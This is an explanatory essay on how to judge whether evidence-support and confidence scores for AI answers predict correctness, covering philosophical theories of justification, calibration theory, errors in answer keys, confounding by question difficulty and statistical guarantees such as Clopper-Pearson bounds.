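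Researchers define agreement, source support and the other kinds of support they measure in AI systems without mentioning truth. So whether answers with more support are right more often has to be tested, and the result can differ between models and question sets. When a measure fails, the failure counts against that measure, not against evidence in general. For example, Goswami's boundary cut failed to measure how good the evidence was on the questions about diplomatic relations.

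### Justified by evidence or by track record

Philosophers disagree about whether a justified belief has to come from a source that is usually right. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that an attitude toward a claim is justified exactly when it fits the evidence the person has at the time. For example, suspending judgment is justified for the claim that the number of ducks in the world is even, because our evidence favors neither side. Under their standard, it doesn't matter how the person got the evidence. In another example, a young physicist is so absorbed in admiring his own paper that he never takes in a colleague's devastating objection. They argue that if his evidence hasn't changed, he is still justified in believing his theory.

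On this view, an answer that fits a mistaken credits page can be as well supported as one that fits a correct page, if nothing else available to the system points to the mistake. How often such answers are true depends on how accurate the pages usually are, which someone has to measure.

Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* credits the view to the 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?*, in which Goldman tried to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. On this view, justified beliefs are mostly true by definition, so the empirical question is which processes are reliable.

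This definition doesn't yet cover degrees of confidence. Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that degrees of confidence, unlike beliefs, generally aren't true or false. *What is justified credence?* (2018) compares two ways around this problem, using two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira's confidence comes from remembering that about nine in ten days like today were followed by sun, while Halim's comes only from liking the sun.

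The calibrationist account, based on work by the philosopher Jeff Dunn, treats a process as reliable if it is calibrated across actual cases and similar possible ones. Of the claims to which it gives 90% confidence, about 90% must be true. Tang's account looks instead at the ground, meaning the evidence on which the person actually relies:

probability that the claim is true, given that ground ≈ confidence in the claim

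*What is justified credence?* argues that exactly the same degrees of confidence are justified on the two accounts once the description of a process includes its ground. On both, Aafira's 90% is justified and Halim's is not.

Both accounts justify the probability a model gives to an answer, but this does not make the answer likely to be true. The model that gives all 365 possible birthdays the same probability has well-justified confidence in each date, although the date it answers with is almost always wrong.

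Someone can also give a justified probability while ignoring good evidence. In another of the paper's examples, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but judges its color only by its number and puts the chance of white at 50%. That probability fits the evidence they used, but all the evidence they had makes white almost certain. A search system can do the same if it retrieves a page that settles the question but bases its confidence only on the topic.

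### Expecting to be calibrated

Calibration needs outcomes, and no amount of internal consistency can replace them. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, knowing everything that happened on earlier days. The forecaster is coherent, which means that the forecasts obey the rules of probability. An evaluator then picks test days by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome. Let p be the share of test days on which it rains and π the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, as the number of test days grows without limit:

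p − π → 0

The rule for picking days can't depend on whether it rains on the day being picked, because an evaluator who picked only dry days would find a rain frequency of zero whatever the forecasts were. Apart from that, the evaluator can test Mondays, days after a storm, or days with a forecast near 30%, and the forecaster expects to be calibrated on each of these sets.

The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, which may differ from the actual weather. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent, even though they will soon turn out to be wrong.

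Oakes (1985) shows that for any forecaster there is a possible world in which the forecasts are badly calibrated. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the chance of rain in this world is 50 points higher than the forecast. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%.

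Dawid found his result troubling because a coherent forecaster has to rule out being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence of it. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system and change them when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent. Evaluators of AI systems already work this way when they use marked answers to correct a model's stated confidence, which relies on the marks being right.

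### Errors in the answer key

Suppose an answer key contains random errors, so that a fraction f of answers get the wrong mark. Then:

apparent accuracy = accuracy × (1 − f) + (1 − accuracy) × f

If 5% of marks are flipped, answers that are 99% accurate appear 94.1% accurate (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05), and answers that are 80% accurate appear 77% accurate. The gap between the two groups therefore shrinks from 19 points to about 17.

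The effect on discrimination is much larger when a model is rarely wrong. This table shows what happens to 10,000 answers that are 99% accurate:

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 9,405 | 495 |
| Actually wrong | 5 | 95 |

Of the 590 answers marked wrong in the answer key, 84% are actually right. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 with a correct key, but only about 0.58 with this one. An evaluator using this key could easily dismiss an excellent support score because it rated the mislabeled answers highly.

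Random errors in an answer key make good scores look worse, but systematic errors can change which score appears better. A key compiled before July 2026 would name Keir Starmer as the British prime minister. A chatbot that found a current page naming Andy Burnham would be marked wrong, and one that answered from old training data would be marked right, so source support would appear to reduce accuracy.

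Strong models have made errors in answer keys hard to ignore. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Its final score with web search was 49 out of 50. The remaining problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution depends on a loose reading of some terms in the question.

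Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six physics benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists looked at the 250 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. In 143 cases the question or its reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. In one of those 95, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference gave √6P/18, which is equal. Only the remaining 12 were mistakes by the model.

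Other questions had no single right answer. One was about the energy of a system of interacting spins but didn't specify a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. An evaluator who samples a model's answers to such a question many times might find them split between two values and record low agreement, although both are reasonable.

In the audit of these four benchmarks, nobody rechecked the questions that the model appeared to get right, so a faulty reference answer that happened to match the model's wrong answer would have gone undetected. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. If the model had earned no credit on those 86, removing them would by itself have raised the score to 82%. The removals are justified if the questions were faulty, but the new score is accurate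 only if the answers originally marked correct were in fact correct. The TriviaQA comparison by Meyer and colleagues had the same limitation.

A selective recheck can also favor one score over another. If an evaluator rechecks only the well-supported answers marked wrong, corrections will raise the accuracy of supported answers and leave the accuracy of unsupported ones unchanged. A fair recheck uses a random sample of answers, including some marked right, and hides both scores from the evaluator. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, sensibly has graders settle disputes by checking both the model's answer and the reference solution against the question as published, then applying the decision to every model. In one problem, the phrase "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" had two reasonable readings, and the graders accepted answers that stated either convention and used it consistently.

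### Circular tests and copied evidence

Even a correct answer key can't properly test a support score if both come from the same measurement. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, by Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), describes a system that predicts correctness from several signals, including how well retrieved passages support each claim and whether code runs successfully. Its training labels include successful code execution and factuality scores derived from retrieved evidence. If a signal and a label come from the same passages or test run, the signal predicts the label because the two are nearly identical.

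Accuracy figures can be misleading if the evaluator marks a claim right when retrieved passages support it and wrong otherwise. Suppose passages support 80 of 100 claims, and 72 of the supported claims and 10 of the 20 unsupported ones are true. The real accuracies are 90% for supported claims and 50% for unsupported ones. The evaluator would report 100% and 0%, even if every passage were false.

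The answer key can also overlap with what is being tested in less obvious ways. If the key is the most common answer from several models, it will favor agreement over other scores. Chandra and colleagues mention that some of the experts used AI tools when they solved the problems for the key. A tool's mistake might then enter the key, and a tested model that made the same mistake would be marked right. This is less likely with hard-to-guess numerical answers than on a multiple-choice test, because the tool and the model would have to share an error in the calculation, but a key written entirely by people would remove the concern.

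Pieces of evidence also need to be independent of one another. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts with even odds and each web page on the subject is right 80% of the time. One page in favor makes the claim 80% likely to be true. Two pages that agree make it:

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

This holds only if, given the truth, a mistake on one page doesn't make the same mistake more likely on the other. If the second page copied the first, the chance that they are right stays at 80%. If there is an even chance that it was copied, the chance that they are right is about 86%. A system that found ten copies and treated them as independent would put the odds at more than a million to one, when the correct odds are four to one.

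Scores from one model overlap in the same way. An operator who combines agreement, answer probability and a self-check may be counting one model's tendency toward an answer three times. Fitting the combination to answers marked right or wrong, as Joren and colleagues did with sufficiency and confidence, largely solves this, because a signal that repeats another gets little extra weight.

A model's judgments about unrelated subjects can share an error too. Dawid discusses a person who gives median estimates for quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and later learns that 80% of the true values were higher. With 100 independent estimates, the chance of this would be less than one in a billion. The person probably tends to guess low across subjects. For the same reason, averaging a model's stated confidence over many topics doesn't cancel out its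 overconfidence.

### Easy and hard questions

Even with a perfect key and independent evidence, supported answers may be more accurate only because they tend to answer easier questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, whether or not its answers have support. Easy questions are more likely to have pages that answer them, so the supported answers contain more of them:

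| | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Share of easy questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported answers | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| Unsupported answers | 90% | 50% | 20% | 58% |

The overall accuracy of the supported answers is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions.

An operator who only has to decide which answers to release can still use this gap. If half of the answers have support, releasing only those raises accuracy from 70% to 82%, even though supported answers are more accurate only because their questions are easier. But finding a supporting page for an answer to a hard question won't make that answer more likely to be right, and support won't help to choose between two answers to the same question. The gap would also disappear if all users asked hard questions.

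Another score, such as stated confidence, may identify the easy questions as well as support does. Suppose the model states 90% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and is right at those rates. Supported and unsupported answers with the same stated confidence are then equally accurate, so support fails the matched-confidence test. An evaluator who can label each question's difficulty can compare the answers within each level, or give both groups the same mix of questions. If half the questions were easy and half were hard, both groups would be 70% accurate.

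The mix of easy and hard questions can also hide a real benefit. Suppose supported answers are 95% accurate on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, while unsupported answers are 90% and 50% accurate. Suppose also that the system searches mainly when a question is hard, so that easy questions make up only 20% of the supported answers but 80% of the unsupported ones. Supported answers are then 63% accurate overall and unsupported ones 82%. GPT-5.3's lower factuality on the prompts where it chose to search is an example of this.

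Comparing answers to the same question removes the problem. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Their contrast set consists of questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. A score that reflects only a question's difficulty or topic is the same for both answers, so it can't be used to identify the correct one.

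One score adds up the probabilities of a model's answers that have the same meaning. On questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, it had an AUROC of 0.886 for the 8-billion-parameter model Marin, almost the same as the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the checkpoints being tested. On the contrast set, the score's AUROC fell to 0.760 and the estimator's to 0.825. The summed probability therefore contains information beyond the difficulty of the question, but less than its result on the full set suggests.

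Even the 0.760 may partly reflect the fact that the later checkpoint is usually the one that is right. On the TriviaQA contrast set for the same model, a rule that always gave later checkpoints higher confidence, regardless of their answers, had an AUROC of 0.783. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives equal weight to cases where the model improved and cases where it got worse.

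### Calibration in groups and on new questions

Whether a confidence score is calibrated depends on which answers it applies to. Suppose the model in the earlier table gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and half of the questions are easy. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but 20 points underconfident on easy questions and 20 points overconfident on hard ones. If 80% of another group's questions are hard, accuracy falls to 58% and the model is 12 points overconfident, even though it behaves as before.

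A model whose stated confidence is 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones would stay calibrated in both settings. A model that is calibrated within each group of questions stays calibrated when the mix of groups changes, as long as its accuracy within each group stays the same. Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect, which means that language models are usually not calibrated at each level of difficulty.

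Dawid gives an example of the same weakness in weather forecasts. A forecaster assumes that rain on one day is independent of rain on the next. After r wet days out of n, the forecast for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches the long-run share of wet days and so becomes calibrated. Suppose half of all days are wet, but the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The forecast then settles near 50%, which is 30 points too low on days that follow rain.

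Every answer belongs to many groups, so checking the accuracy of a few groups doesn't settle how likely an answer is to be right. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In an example from *What is justified credence?*, someone sees a piece of red cloth and becomes confident that it is there. The process that produced this confidence could be described as "believing what one sees" or "believing what one sees in good light", and these have different success rates. Similarly, a medical answer that cites a review of clinical trials belongs with all cited answers, with medical answers, and with answers that cite such reviews. If these groups are 75%, 60% and 85% accurate, each figure correctly describes its group, but none is the only correct estimate of the chance that this answer is right.

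Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer marked answers, and the narrowest contain only one. Dawid doubts that anyone could pick out a set of days that are alike in every relevant respect, or that different forecasters would agree on the set. In practice, an evaluator has to choose the groups before looking at the results, usually based on differences in users or in the consequences of errors. A hospital, for example, would want separate figures for diagnoses and for appointment times.

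Calibration also depends on the version of the model. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues trained confidence estimators on early checkpoints and tested them on later ones. Estimators that performed equally well on one checkpoint could behave very differently on another, because many different rules fit the same set of marked answers. A rule such as "questions about obscure people are usually answered wrongly" stops working when the model learns about those people. Training on several checkpoints at once improved the results on the contrast sets. An operator who replaces a model with a newer version should therefore expect to recalibrate the confidence scores.

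### Guarantees for released answers

Some methods promise that the error rate among the answers a system releases will stay below a limit. They use a set of marked answers to choose a cutoff for a score, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image labels. Suppose that a cutoff keeps m marked answers and that w of them are wrong. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the error rate U at which so few errors would be just barely plausible:

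probability of at most w errors in m answers, if the error rate is U = δ

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With no errors, the probability is (1 − U)ᵐ, which gives:

U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

If a system makes no errors in 100 answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 3%. An operator who wants to promise an error rate below 1% at the same confidence level needs 299 answers without an error.

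| Errors in 100 kept answers | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% |

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, apply this bound to language models. The operator chooses a limit α for the error rate, and the method looks for the loosest cutoff that keeps the bound within it. The promise is:

probability that the error rate of the kept answers is at most α ≥ 1 − δ

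Testing many cutoffs makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. One solution is to fix a list of cutoffs in advance, test them from strictest to loosest, and choose the last one before the bound first exceeds α. This procedure can choose a cutoff that is too loose only if the first too-loose cutoff on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The strictest cutoff must keep a reasonable number of answers, because even 28 right answers with no errors give a bound just above 10%.

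The formal definition in *COIN* follows this rule, but its practical instructions assume that the error rate rises as the cutoff loosens, and so take the loosest cutoff whose bound is within the limit. Each cutoff that is too loose then has a chance to pass by luck, so the risk that the chosen cutoff's true error rate exceeds the limit can be more than 5%.

In tests of five language models on two sets of questions, the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed below the chosen limits. An average doesn't show how often single splits went over, however, and that is what the promise concerns. The researchers also tried a simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

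U = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m)

With no errors in 100 answers, this bound puts the error rate at no more than 12%, while Clopper-Pearson puts it at no more than 3%. The bound is never tighter than Clopper-Pearson, so it can't keep more answers. Yet for the model Vicuna-13B with a 25% error limit, the paper reports that it keeps 92% of the right answers, compared with 79% for Clopper-Pearson. This is because the paper scores a split as zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeds the limit. Clopper-Pearson keeps the error rate just under the limit, so ordinary variation pushes it over more often.

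The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, so it doesn't show that a score is good. If a score can't separate right answers from wrong ones and 40% of answers are wrong, hardly any cutoff will meet a 10% error limit, and the system will release almost nothing. To compare support with stated confidence, an operator can set the same limit for both and see which lets the system release more right answers.

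Even a valid guarantee covers only the average error rate over the released answers. With an error limit of 10%, a system could release 90% of its answers to easy questions, with 5% of them wrong, and the other 10% to hard questions, with half of them wrong. The overall error rate is 9.5%, which is within the limit, but someone who asks only hard questions would find that half of the answers they receive are wrong.

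The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as an error. By default, COIN counts an answer to an open question as correct if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7. Two sentences that give different years for the same event can be very similar, so the true error rate may be higher than the guaranteed one. Errors in the answer key can instead make the error rate look higher than it is. If 5% of the marks are flipped, answers that are wrong 1% of the time appear wrong 5.9% of the time, and a system with a 5% error limit would usually withhold them.

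The mathematics also requires the marked questions to represent future ones. Many guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the marked and future questions together wouldn't change the probability of any result. The Clopper-Pearson bound needs a stronger assumption, and *COIN* assumes that questions are drawn independently from one fixed source. Suppose an operator tests ten rewordings of each of ten facts, and the model gets either every version of a fact right or every version wrong. A perfect score on these 100 questions then amounts to only ten independent successes, so the upper bound on the error rate is 26%, not 3%.

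Researchers often call such guarantees "distribution-free" because they hold for any distribution of questions, as long as that distribution stays the same. Oehri and colleagues describe their system as valid under distribution shift, but exchangeability alone can't guarantee this. In the example with easy and hard questions, supported answers were wrong 18% of the time when 80% of them concerned easy questions. If that share falls to 50%, they are wrong 30% of the time, and the increase can't be detected from the original marked answers.

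An operator can detect such a change only by marking new answers. If the error rate is still 3%, a random sample of 100 released answers has only about a 3% chance of containing seven or more errors, so finding that many would be a good reason to choose a new cutoff.
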